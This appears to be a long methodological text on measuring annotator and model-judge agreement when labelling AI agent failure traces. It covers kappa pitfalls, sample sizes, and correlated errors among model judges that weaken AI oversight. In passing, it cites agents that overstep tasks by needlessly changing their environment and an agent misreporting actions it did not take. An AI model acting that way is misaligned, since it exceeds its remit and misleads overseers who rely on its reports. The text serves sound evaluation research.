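*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their task, for example by installing packages nobody asked for. It uses model judges to detect four kinds of violation and checks the judges on 200 traces. Three people labelled each trace, and the majority label became the reference. Each cell below gives raw agreement with that label, followed by Cohen's kappa.

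| Judge | Did not read the right files | Did not follow instructions | Changed the environment needlessly | Used excessive resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the kappa values near or below zero largely to the prevalence paradox. Agents seldom changed the environment or exhausted resources while writing functions or managing files, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) was close to 1 and a few disagreements were enough to lower kappa.

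Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative kappa for the environment implies that the judge and the people never flagged the same trace, assuming that kappa and the agreement rate cover the same 200 traces. They agreed on 98.0% of the traces, which leaves four disagreements. If they had both flagged even one of the same traces, kappa would have been about 0.33. The same reasoning applies to Gemini-3-Flash, which disagreed with people on 15 traces about the environment and 13 about resources. Kappa is so sensitive here because violations are rare, but positive agreement in these four cells is zero, and using a different coefficient would not change that.

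This matters for the benchmark because Do and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Flash as their main judge. They report that one agent changed its environment needlessly in 53% of the tasks that involved running or testing code. In the 200 checked traces, people confirmed none of the judge's flags for that violation. The judge may still be good at spotting such changes, since the sample had too few violations to show much either way. Having people review more traces that the judge had flagged would be more informative than switching to AC1.

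Some results in the table are unrelated to the paradox. DeepSeek-V3.2 disagreed with people about resource use on 104 of the 200 traces, which is low agreement by any measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 85.0% of traces about reading the right files, but a judge that always gave the most common answer would have matched them about as often. Gemini-3-Flash's two figures for that violation imply that roughly 86% of the traces had the same human label.

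### Choices that change the number

A taxonomy with 14 failure modes produces 14 yes-or-no decisions per trace, which researchers can combine into one agreement coefficient in several ways. Menzner and Leidner work through an example in which three annotators marked which of 31 types of bias appeared in four news sentences. Four sentences are enough to compare the methods, but far too few to judge the annotators.

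Raw agreement over all the decisions is 91.4%. Pooling every decision in one table, with a single rate of "yes" for all 31 types, gives a kappa-type coefficient of 0.38. Calculating the agreement expected by chance (Pe) separately for each type before combining them gives 0.23. A plain average of the coefficients for the 11 types that anyone used is 0.19. The single table gives the highest value because annotators who know only which types are common will agree more often than its overall rate predicts. The coefficients for individual types range from −0.13 to 1.00, and none of the three summaries shows that spread.

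The method that gives 0.23 is a weighted average in which each type counts in proportion to 2p(1 − p), so the common types count the most. The 20 types that nobody selected have no weight in this average, but dropping them lowers AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65 and PABAK from 0.83 to 0.52. A team could therefore raise either coefficient by adding failure types that never occur.

For step labels, researchers must also decide whether two annotators who name neighbouring steps agree. Suppose a trace has 40 steps and each annotator picks one at random. They will name the same step 2.5% of the time, but they will land within two steps of each other 12% of the time and within five steps 26% of the time. In a ten-step trace, they will land within two steps of each other 44% of the time. A higher score under a looser rule is therefore partly due to chance, so researchers have to compute Pe with the same tolerance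 and trace lengths as Po. Chance agreement will be higher still if annotators tend to look for errors in the same part of the trace.

Weighted coefficients avoid a sharp cut-off by counting disagreements as worse the further apart the labels are. In the geospatial study, all the disagreements on one ordered scale of about four levels were one level apart, and a kappa weighted by squared distance was 0.912, higher than the unweighted value. Weighting suits ordered levels better than step numbers, because a small difference in step number can be a large difference in what went wrong. For example, step 12 may be a harmless search and step 13 a fatal misreading of its result.

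Agreement should be calculated from the labels annotators choose independently, before they discuss their differences. Annotators who discuss every disagreement until they resolve it will always reach 100%, so agreement measured afterwards can't show whether other people would choose the same labels. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports the agreement between its annotators' independent labels, before they settled their differences to produce the reference labels.

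Annotators can discuss definitions and still produce independent labels afterwards, provided they label new traces. If they revised the codebook around particular traces, they have already argued about those cases and wrote the revised rules partly to settle them.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle uncertain labels. The second human reviewer in Beesetty's study marked 21 of the 142 answers "unclear". Leaving those out gives a kappa of 0.659 between the two human reviewers. Counting them as "no" gives 0.650, and counting them as "yes" gives 0.467. Leaving out the unclear answers removes the ones on which people would probably have disagreed most.

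The selection of traces also affects kappa. Beesetty balanced the sample across the model's earlier verdicts so that it contained enough flagged answers to compare. This is a sensible way to study a rare label, but it changes the label frequencies used to calculate Pe. Kappa for a balanced sample may therefore differ considerably from kappa for the full collection, even if the annotators behave the same way.

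### How many traces are enough?

A coefficient from a small sample is only an estimate, and a different set of traces would have given another value. For large samples, the standard error of kappa is approximately the square root of Po(1 − Po) / [n(1 − Pe)²], where n is the number of traces. The 95% confidence interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI* uses this method to plan a dental study.

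The table shows the formula's results at a kappa of 0.60 for two failure modes, one that both annotators mark in half of the traces and one that both mark in a tenth.

| Traces | Interval when half are marked | Interval when a tenth are marked |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.60 ± 0.40 | 0.60 ± 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.60 ± 0.22 | 0.60 ± 0.40 |
| 150 | 0.60 ± 0.13 | 0.60 ± 0.23 |

With 15 traces, even the common mode has an interval from 0.20 to 1.00, which rules out very little. For the rare mode, each annotator would have marked only one or two traces, so the formula gives an impossible upper limit above 1. The formula is meant for large samples and does not apply here, which suggests that 15 traces are too few to measure agreement on a rare mode. Even in the favourable case where half of the items are positive, *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* calculates that estimating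 a kappa of 0.70 to within 0.05 takes 784 items.

For Beesetty's 142 answers, the formula gives an interval from −0.06 to 0.24 around the kappa of 0.093. The three coefficients for that table, 0.093, 0.013 and 0.015, differ by less than the sampling uncertainty, so the choice between them matters much less there than it does for a rare failure mode.

A bootstrap is another way to get an interval. The researcher draws many samples of the same size from the labelled items, with repeats allowed, and calculates kappa for each. For the 121 answers that neither human reviewer marked as unclear, Beesetty's bootstrap interval is 0.514 to 0.785, and the formula gives nearly the same result. When each trace has several decisions, the researcher should draw whole traces, because decisions about the same trace are related. Cemri and colleagues' three development rounds for MAST covered 15 traces and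 210 decisions per annotator, which are less informative than 210 decisions about separate traces would be.

As with the error rate in the computer-use audit, none of these intervals accounts for the choice of annotators, and a third person could read the codebook quite differently.

### Where "substantial" comes from

Papers often describe kappa values in words, mostly using a scale the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. The scale calls values up to 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. No experiment established that labels become safe to use at 0.61, where "substantial" begins. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

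Other papers use different thresholds. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.60 as one standard for strong agreement between human annotators and notes that many texts require 0.80. *Reading Between The Lines* sets its own threshold for strong agreement between a model judge and people, a PABAK of at least 0.70. For a yes-or-no label, this means at least 85% raw agreement. If an outcome occurs in fewer than 15% of cases, a judge that never reports it will meet this threshold.

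Using the same verbal labels for different coefficients causes further problems. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the Landis and Koch scale for AC1. In the invented table, the rare mode with one shared flag has "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. In Menzner and Leidner's more extreme example, the three annotators used each type of bias at rates that kept AC1 from falling below 0.83, so their agreement would have been labelled "almost perfect" however badly their choices matched.

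How much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for. A team looking for the most common fault in its agent can tolerate more disagreement than one training a verifier on individual labels. Beesetty reports the coefficients without the verbal scale, leaving readers to decide whether the agreement is high enough.

### What a report has to state

When two annotators apply a yes-or-no label, the most useful thing to publish is the table of four counts for each failure mode. Readers can use it to calculate raw, positive and negative agreement and every coefficient described here, and to see whether the annotators ever flagged the same trace. With more annotators or categories, publishing each annotator's labels from before any discussion serves the same purpose.

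Readers need to know how many traces the counts cover, how the researchers selected them, and whether anyone had used the same traces to revise the codebook. They also need to know how many people or models labelled each trace, whether the labellers could see one another's labels, and how the researchers handled missing and unclear answers. For step labels, readers also need the tolerance and the agreement expected by chance under that tolerance.

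If the report combines several failure modes into one coefficient, it should name the formula, explain how the modes were combined, and also give the result for each mode. Menzner and Leidner add that it should state whether annotators considered every mode, since otherwise an unmarked mode may only mean that nobody checked for it. They also ask researchers to choose the main coefficient before seeing the results. A team that calculates kappa, PABAK and AC1 for a rare failure mode will nearly always find one that looks good.

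## How well do people and models agree?

Agreement between a person and a model is hard to interpret without a figure for agreement between two people on the same items, which not every team collects. Suppose a person and a model agree at a kappa of 0.40 on some failure mode. If two people agree at 0.85 on the same traces, the model labels the traces differently from people, and a better prompt might fix that. If the two people agree at only 0.42, the model does about as well as can be expected, and the definition of the failure mode needs improving. An experiment on mathematics answers shows how much the human–human figure can change the conclusion.

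### Native speakers and a model on the same wrong answers

The 142 wrong answers in the kappa example come from Beesetty's study of how language models fail at school-level word problems. Twelve models attempted the problems in eleven languages, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, then checked every answer for signs of failure. The main failure of interest was "Compositional Collapse", in which a model explicitly notes something the problem requires, such as a rate that changes partway through, and later drops or misuses it. Each trace is a single written solution with no tools or web pages, so the numbers do not apply to agents. But as with many agent failure modes, the annotator must decide what the model had taken in and whether it acted on that information.

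Native speakers, one for each language, reviewed 179 of these answers. They saw the same question, reference answer and output as the inspector, though Beesetty had shortened a few long outputs. They decided whether the final answer was correct and, if it was wrong, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. For the second judgement, they had a short definition and one example. They did not see the inspector's verdict or the name of the category.

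The reviewers and the inspector agreed on correctness with a kappa of 0.932, differing on only four answers. In all four, the text was cut off, either in the reviewer's copy or in the model's output. Kappa for the category was 0.093 across the 142 answers that the reviewers had judged wrong. The high agreement on correctness makes it unlikely that careless reviewers or illegible answers caused the low agreement on category.

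The two remaining explanations were that the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently, and that the inspector was applying it in its own way. Testing another model could not settle which was correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the inspector's prompt, agreed with the inspector at 0.348, but with only one set of human labels, that could equally have meant that the models were right and the reviewers had misunderstood the task.

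Beesetty therefore asked a different native speaker of each language to relabel the 142 answers without seeing any earlier labels. The new reviewers marked 21 answers "unclear", which leaves 121. The rows for the rerun cover only 106 answers, because the model marked another 15 unclear.

| Pair of annotators | Answers | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewers and second reviewers | 121 | 0.659 | 83.5% |
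| First reviewers and inspector | 121 | 0.074 | 50.4% |
| Second reviewers and inspector | 121 | 0.094 | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and inspector | 121 | 0.333 | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and second reviewers | 121 | 0.090 | 52.9% |
| Rerun with human instructions and first reviewers | 106 | 0.537 | 77.4% |
| Rerun with human instructions and second reviewers | 106 | 0.636 | 82.1% |
| Rerun with human instructions and inspector | 106 | 0.197 | 58.5% |

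The reviewers shared only the definition and the example, yet they agreed at 0.659. The category was therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently, and the inspector was the outlier. To test whether the model or its prompt was at fault, Beesetty gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' exact instructions. Its agreement with the second reviewers on the same 106 answers rose from 0.147 with the original prompt to 0.636. It labelled 44.3% of the answers as Compositional Collapse, close to the 40.5% to 42.1% labelled by people.

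Without the second reviewers, this rerun's kappa of 0.537 with the first reviewers would still have suggested that the new prompt helped, but Beesetty could not have known whether 0.537 was close to the best possible or far below it. If the rerun had failed, he could not have told whether the category was vague or the model was unsuitable. Because the first and second reviewers agreed with each other, Beesetty could rule out the category as the problem and blame the prompt.

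The original prompt differed from the human instructions in four ways. It counted any detail the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' definition covered only noticing. It asked for evidence of three failure modes in every answer, which encourages an annotator to find some, while the reviewers answered one yes-or-no question. It contained no example. It also told the model to judge against the reference answer, which caused trouble where a faulty translation had changed the problem. Beesetty changed all four at once, so cannot say which changes mattered.

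Calling the original inspector wrong is also too simple, because the wording "noticed or invented" counts invented details and so covers a somewhat wider category under the same name. Nobody had an independent record of what each model had noticed, so Beesetty claims only that people do not reproduce the inspector's labels.

The model's 0.636 can't be compared directly with people's 0.659, because it leaves out the 15 answers that the model marked unclear. If those answers were hard, people probably agreed better than 0.659 on the other 106. The model's value is also imprecise, with an interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.78 by the large-sample formula. Everyone who agreed had read the same example, so they may have copied its narrow interpretation. Beesetty suggests testing this with another round that uses a different example or none.

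Each round had one reviewer per language, so nobody can tell a strict reviewer from a language in which models make fewer such errors. Beesetty was the Telugu reviewer in the first round. The first reviewers never chose "not sure" in 179 judgements, while the second reviewers chose it 21 times, which suggests the task differed somewhat between rounds. The study covers only one category, which Beesetty defined, and eight underlying problem types. It shows that a prompt can cause a gap this large, but not how often prompts do so.

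### Agent studies that report both figures

In 2026, three teams studying agents measured how well people agreed with each other as well as with a model. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to mark 17 types of error in failed runs, mostly on hard mathematics and science questions. Two people marked the same types in 42 runs.

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that each see half of a puzzle and have to talk to solve it. A model judged four things about each conversation: whether every claim came from information in one of the halves, whether an agent asked its partner a specific question, whether the agents set out their combined information before deciding, and whether the agent receiving an answer recomputed it. Four experts labelled 100 conversations using the same definitions.

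In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents folders of public-service records and instructions as loose as "Do what you want." Seven practitioners with doctorates in information systems rated 289 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same runs. Agreement between people and the model reached the target of 0.61 on seven of nine fields. The table shows the two that fell short, and its last row repeats the figures from the audit by Dong and colleagues for comparison.

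| What the annotators judged | Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 types of error, pooled | Zhou and colleagues | 0.472 | 0.538 |
| Every claim has a source | Sun and colleagues | 0.398 | 0.707 |
| An agent asked its partner | Sun and colleagues | 0.650 | 0.668 |
| The agents combined their information | Sun and colleagues | 0.694 | 0.725 |
| The receiving agent recomputed | Sun and colleagues | 0.567 | 0.508 |
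| System security | Kozachek and Srivastava | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Substance of the written files | Kozachek and Srivastava | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Benchmark failures, re-examined | Dong and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.19 to 0.32 |

In six of the eight rows, the model agrees with people more than people agree with each other. Much of this advantage comes from how each team calculated its figures, so it is weak evidence that the model is the better annotator.

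Zhou and colleagues average the model's agreement with each of their two annotators, but the two rates differ widely. The model matched one annotator on 91.5% of the 714 decisions and the other on 84.5%, while the annotators matched each other on 86.8%. The published rates imply that the annotators marked about 91 and 117 errors, with about 57 in common. The model marked about 120, sharing about 88 with one annotator and 50 with the other, so its labels closely resemble those of only one of them. A different pair of annotators could have produced a higher or lower average, and the figures don't show which of these two judged the runs better. The intervals for agreement also overlap, at 0.393 to 0.554 between the annotators and 0.470 to 0.602 between the model and the annotators.

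Sun and colleagues compare their judge with the majority vote of the four experts. A vote cancels some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than any single expert. They say this is why the judge's agreement with the vote is 0.707 on whether every claim has a source, while the experts' agreement with each other is only 0.398. Whether an annotator finds every made-up value in a long conversation depends on how strict they are, and the experts were not equally strict.

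A fairer test would measure a fifth expert, as good as the other four, against the same vote. By a rough calculation, that expert would match the vote at about 0.52 on sources, 0.76 on asking, 0.80 on combining and 0.69 on recomputing. This assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common, that each expert's errors are random and independent, and that a coin toss settles ties. The judge does better than the fifth expert on sources, so voting accounts for only part of its lead there. It does worse on the other three questions, most clearly on recomputing. With 100 conversations, the gaps on asking and combining could be chance, but neither is evidence that the judge outperforms an expert.

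In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, people also disagreed with each other on the two fields where the model did badly. One simple explanation is that no model can match people who do not match each other. However, only 59 runs had two human ratings. Even in the favourable case of an evenly split yes-or-no label, a kappa of 0.12 from 59 runs has an interval of about ±0.25, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.30 means little. The team also revised its taxonomy on these runs before rerunning the model, and it calls the results calibration, not a held-out test. Because the figure for substance was weak, the team sensibly checked the budget figures and counts in the agents' files against the records instead of relying on quality ratings.

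The audit by Dong and colleagues shows the opposite pattern. It resembles Beesetty's result before the rerun and suggests that the problem is the models or their instructions. Giving the models the reviewers' exact instructions would be an easy way to find out which.

### When one figure is missing

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used GPT-OSS-120B to label 947,383 agent steps with ten groups of behaviour, such as planning, reasoning and executing. These labels describe ordinary behaviour as well as errors, but the team made them in the same way as failure labels. To check the model's labels, one person labelled 56 steps from eight traces. Kappa between the person and the model was 0.30 across all decisions, and ranged from −0.16 for evaluating to 0.43 for retrieving information. The model marked planning in 22 steps and reasoning in 18, while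 the person marked them in 11 and 8. The person marked memory use in 13 steps, and the model marked it in none.

Only one person labelled those steps, so readers cannot tell whether the prompt was poor or the taxonomy is hard for anyone to apply. Beesetty had the same problem after the first round of reviews.

The doubt matters for the study's results because Zhao and colleagues use the labels to describe lasting traits of models, such as how "planful" they are. Of the 31 measures of agents' actions that passed their tests, 20 involve planning or reasoning, for which kappa with the person was 0.22 and 0.14, respectively. The tests required each measure to be stable and to distinguish between models, so the labels are at least consistent, but a model annotator that mistakes a certain writing style for planning would also produce stable differences. Checking whether a person would also call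 those steps planning would require human labels for far more than 56 steps.

*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs, compares human labels with its own final labels. Three graduate students with a background in agent safety independently labelled 50 unsafe runs. On average, they matched the final labels on 84.7% of runs for the source of the risk, and on the same share for the harm that could follow. This differs from agreement between two annotators because the final labels had already been audited, but it does at least show that people outside the original labelling can recover those labels from the written definitions. The best model identified the failure mode correctly only 16.5% of the time, which the paper attributes partly to ambiguity in the failure-mode labels.

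### Agreeing on where and on what

In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each failed run with its critical step, the phase of work in which the error occurred, and a category of error. They agreed more about where a run went wrong than about what kind of error it was. On the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, Fleiss' kappa was 0.67 for the step, 0.42 for the phase and 0.38 for the category. On τ²-Bench, where agents handle customer-service conversations, it was 0.91 for the step and lower for the other two.

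Agreement was higher on the step than on the category partly because of the method. Annotators could start from steps suggested by models, which may have led them to choose the same one. The released SWE-Bench Pro set also leaves out every run on which no two annotators chose the same step. The team labelled 110 runs and kept 86. Pairs of annotators agreed on the step 66.7% of the time in the kept runs and, by definition, never in the 24 discarded runs. Agreement on the step over all 110 runs was therefore about 52%, almost the same as the 52.4% agreement on the category in the kept runs.

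The published figures for the category imply that about 23% agreement would arise by chance. Chance agreement is far lower for a choice among dozens of steps, so 52% is a better result for a step than for a category. Still, on long software runs, two careful people who each name one critical step will name different ones almost half the time.

### Why the figures spread so widely

A longer list of categories gives annotators more ways to disagree. When Zhao and colleagues moved from the ten groups to 46 narrower behaviours, positive agreement between the person and the model fell from 0.45 to 0.30. Part of that drop follows from the grouping itself, since annotators who agree on a narrow behaviour also agree on its group. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people chose from only four labels for each action of a computer-use agent and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. An experienced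 annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty areas, which may have reduced disagreement.

The length of the list does not predict agreement on its own, though. Annotators in Zhou and colleagues' study only had to decide whether each of 17 errors was present, and their agreement was 0.472. Those in Li and colleagues' study reached 0.65 when choosing among 65 types of failure described in GitHub discussions. Developers who report a bug have usually explained part of it already, but annotators working from a raw trace have to explain the whole failure themselves.

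Beesetty's two prompts and the weak agreement in Li and colleagues' pilot show that definitions can matter a great deal. But longer definitions do not guarantee agreement. Zhou and colleagues' codebook lists the evidence required for each error and the similar cases to exclude. Before marking repetition, an annotator has to compare at least two cycles, rule out justified retries, and find no new evidence, progress or "meaningful input changes". Even with a rule this careful, people can still differ on which input changes are meaningful.

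Labels for something visible leave less room for disagreement. In the first round of ratings by Kozachek and Srivastava, people and the model agreed at above 0.9 on labels such as exploring the files and ending the run. Agreement was weak on the substance field, where raters had to judge quality on a five-point scale.

Agreement also depends on what evidence the annotators see. All four of Beesetty's disagreements about correctness came from missing text, and the two models in the audit by Dong and colleagues agreed less without screenshots. Extra material can also raise agreement without making the annotators more accurate. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, two people independently finalised the labels of every failed run and reached kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. Both read the full trace, but they also started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6,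 which included supporting evidence, so they would agree on any mistake in the draft that they both left unchanged.

Agreement depends on which annotators are compared, even when they read the same traces and follow the same guideline. Sun and colleagues had four experts judge whether the receiving agent had recomputed the answer. Agreement was 0.696 for one pair and 0.368 for another, so with only two experts the team could have reported either figure.

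Training probably helps, but these studies give little evidence of how much. Human agreement on MAST fell from 0.88 to 0.79, perhaps because the annotators had less practice together or because the traces were unfamiliar. To separate the two explanations, a team would have to train only some annotators, then give all of them the same new traces.

### Why coefficients from different datasets cannot be ranked

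These values can't be used to rank the datasets by label quality. The 0.84 in *When Actions Go Off-Task* and the 0.472 from Zhou and colleagues, for example, come from different coefficients, agents, questions and rules for choosing what to label. Two equally skilled annotators would get different kappas on the two datasets if one contained more borderline cases or rarer errors. The 0.84 measures how well three people agreed when sorting selected actions into four groups, not how well they would have agreed on 17 types of error in a long failed run.

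The choice of items alone can change the result. After reviewers of six languages had finished, Beesetty calculated an interim kappa of 0.280 between the reviewers and the inspector. Their failure rates were also close, at 58.6% for the reviewers and 62.1% for the inspector. With all eleven languages and the same category, prompt and inspector, kappa fell to 0.093 and the rates moved apart to 36.6% and 66.2%. The early reviews happened to cover the languages in which models performed best. A team that stopped there would have reported three times the agreement and seen no sign that the inspector was marking too many failures.

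Comparisons within one dataset are much safer if the items and the formula stay the same. The rise from 0.147 to 0.636 meets that condition because Beesetty used the same model for both values and measured them on the same 106 answers, against the same people's labels.

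## Is agreement between a person and a model independent evidence?

Once Claude Sonnet 5 had the reviewers' instructions, it agreed with Beesetty's native speakers about as well as they agreed with each other. This agreement is a good reason to let the model label more answers, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because two annotators can also agree by making the same mistake. How often that happens depends on whether their errors are related.

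In an invented example, half the traces in a set show a failure mode. A person and a model each mislabel 20% of the traces, missing the failure as often as they report one that isn't there. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the traces and both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. With a yes-or-no label, two wrong labels always match, so the person and the model agree on 64% + 4% = 68% of the traces.

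The correlation between the annotators' errors is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when both err on exactly the same traces. If it is 0.5, both annotators are wrong on 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12% of the traces.

| | Unrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Raw agreement | 68% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.68 |
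| Agreed labels that are wrong | 5.9% | 14.3% |

The annotators are no more accurate in the right-hand column, but kappa is almost twice as high, and the labels they agree on are wrong more than twice as often. If a team sent only the disagreements to a reviewer, who settled them all correctly, 96% of the finished labels would be correct with unrelated errors and 88% with related ones, although the reviewer would have half as many traces to settle when the errors were related.

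A team can't distinguish these situations from agreement alone. Two annotators with unrelated errors who each mislabel 8.8% of traces also agree on 84% and have a kappa of 0.68, but only 0.9% of their agreed labels are wrong. So at the same kappa, about one in a hundred agreed labels could be wrong, or one in seven. To find out which error rate applies, the team needs some traces whose correct labels it knows from another source.

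### How a person and a model come to share errors

Some traces are harder than others for every annotator. Suppose each annotator mislabels 5% of the easy half of a collection and 35% of the hard half, for an overall error rate of 20%. Even if their errors are unrelated within each half, both are wrong on 6.25% of all traces, compared with 4% if all traces were equally hard. The error correlation is 0.14, and 8.6% of the agreed labels are wrong.

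People and models seem to find the same material hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three trained doctoral students and 165 crowdworkers. Recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. Models and students disagreed mostly on texts where the students also disagreed with each other, and the models disagreed more with one another on those texts too.

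The paper treats these texts as borderline cases, where a model that disagrees with the human label is not necessarily wrong. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among people and among sufficiently capable models. But a clearer rule raises agreement even when the rule is wrong. If a codebook defines every repeated click as a planning loop, a person and a model can both follow it perfectly and mislabel the same runs.

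Annotators who read the same trace have the same gaps in their evidence. If an agent misreports its own actions, for example by claiming to have applied a search filter when it didn't, it could mislead both a person and a model.

None of these studies measured how strongly a person's and a model's errors correlate on agent traces. Doing so would require correct labels that came from neither the person nor the model.

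### Models share errors with each other

Errors shared between models are easier to study, because researchers can use questions with an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

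Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for marking another's. A wrong answer counted as correct if the marking model had made the same mistake, so each marking model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A model annotator could fail on agent traces in the same way. If it would misread a tool's output as the agent did, it is unlikely to label that step as an error.

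Earlier research found that models favour their own output, a bias called self-preference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that the bias extends to similar models. Nine models judged free-text answers without an answer key, and the study measured real accuracy using the same questions in multiple-choice form. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, against 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and Llama's was 51%. For all nine judges, similarity between the judge and the judged model still predicted the score after controlling for accuracy. Choosing an annotator model other than the agent's own therefore removes only part of the bias.

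Those judges date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Adjusting for how hard weaker models found each pair hardly changed the correlation between leading models on this dataset. Hossain and colleagues do not identify the cause.

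A model can agree closely with people and still share its mistakes with other models. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many communities, individual model judges agreed with human annotators on whether answers were correct at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the agreement between people. However, the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

When two judges seem to make the same error, sometimes the reference labels may be wrong instead. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that both were wrong in the same places. Shared training could explain this, but so could human raters who followed conventions missing from the rubric. The data can't separate these explanations. If the raters did follow unwritten conventions, better instructions would help more than a different judge.

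Two closely related judges can be almost interchangeable on agent traces. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for the first mistake in 52 of 57 traces.

### The effective number of annotators

A standard formula from survey sampling converts a group of annotators with related errors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

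effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of annotators and r is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n uncorrelated errors divides the variance by n, but positively correlated errors cancel less, so averaging them divides the variance only by the effective number. Two annotators with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 independent ones.

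Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models labelled whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for e-commerce data, applied the same formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt.

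| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| SynthAVE | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Adding more judges soon helps little. However many judges a panel has, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 2.6 when the correlation r is 0.39. In Kohli's panel, the first five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent judges on average, and the other four added 0.22.

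All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of these items also divided the 100 people, so "wrong" may just mean that most people chose a different label. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli estimates that people's errors also overlap, but less, so that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

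The effective number measures how much separate evidence a panel provides, not how often its majority is right. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was correct on 93.3% of pairs. A mixed panel of 11 leading and smaller models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was correct on only 91.5%. A few accurate judges with similar errors can therefore outperform a more varied panel that includes weak ones, although on another dataset the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

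The correlation matters most when a team calculates how certain its results are. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 response pairs from one part of their data and tested whether ten judges preferred one set of responses. When they counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations, 79% of the samples gave a statistically significant result, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once. A team that compares two agents using labels from several models should likewise count each trace as one observation, however many models labelled it.

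### Inferring the truth from several annotators

Majority voting counts every annotator equally. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is without knowing any correct labels. It can use the majority vote as its first guess at the correct labels. From that guess, it estimates each annotator's error rates, such as how often they answer "no" when the failure is present. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to annotators with lower estimated error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

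The method is useful when annotators differ in skill, and it can detect an annotator who says "yes" too readily. But it assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. Suppose three annotators, each right 80% of the time, all say that a failure is present, and half of traces contain it. If their errors are independent, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If the three always make the same mistakes, the second and third labels add no information, and the probability is still 80%.

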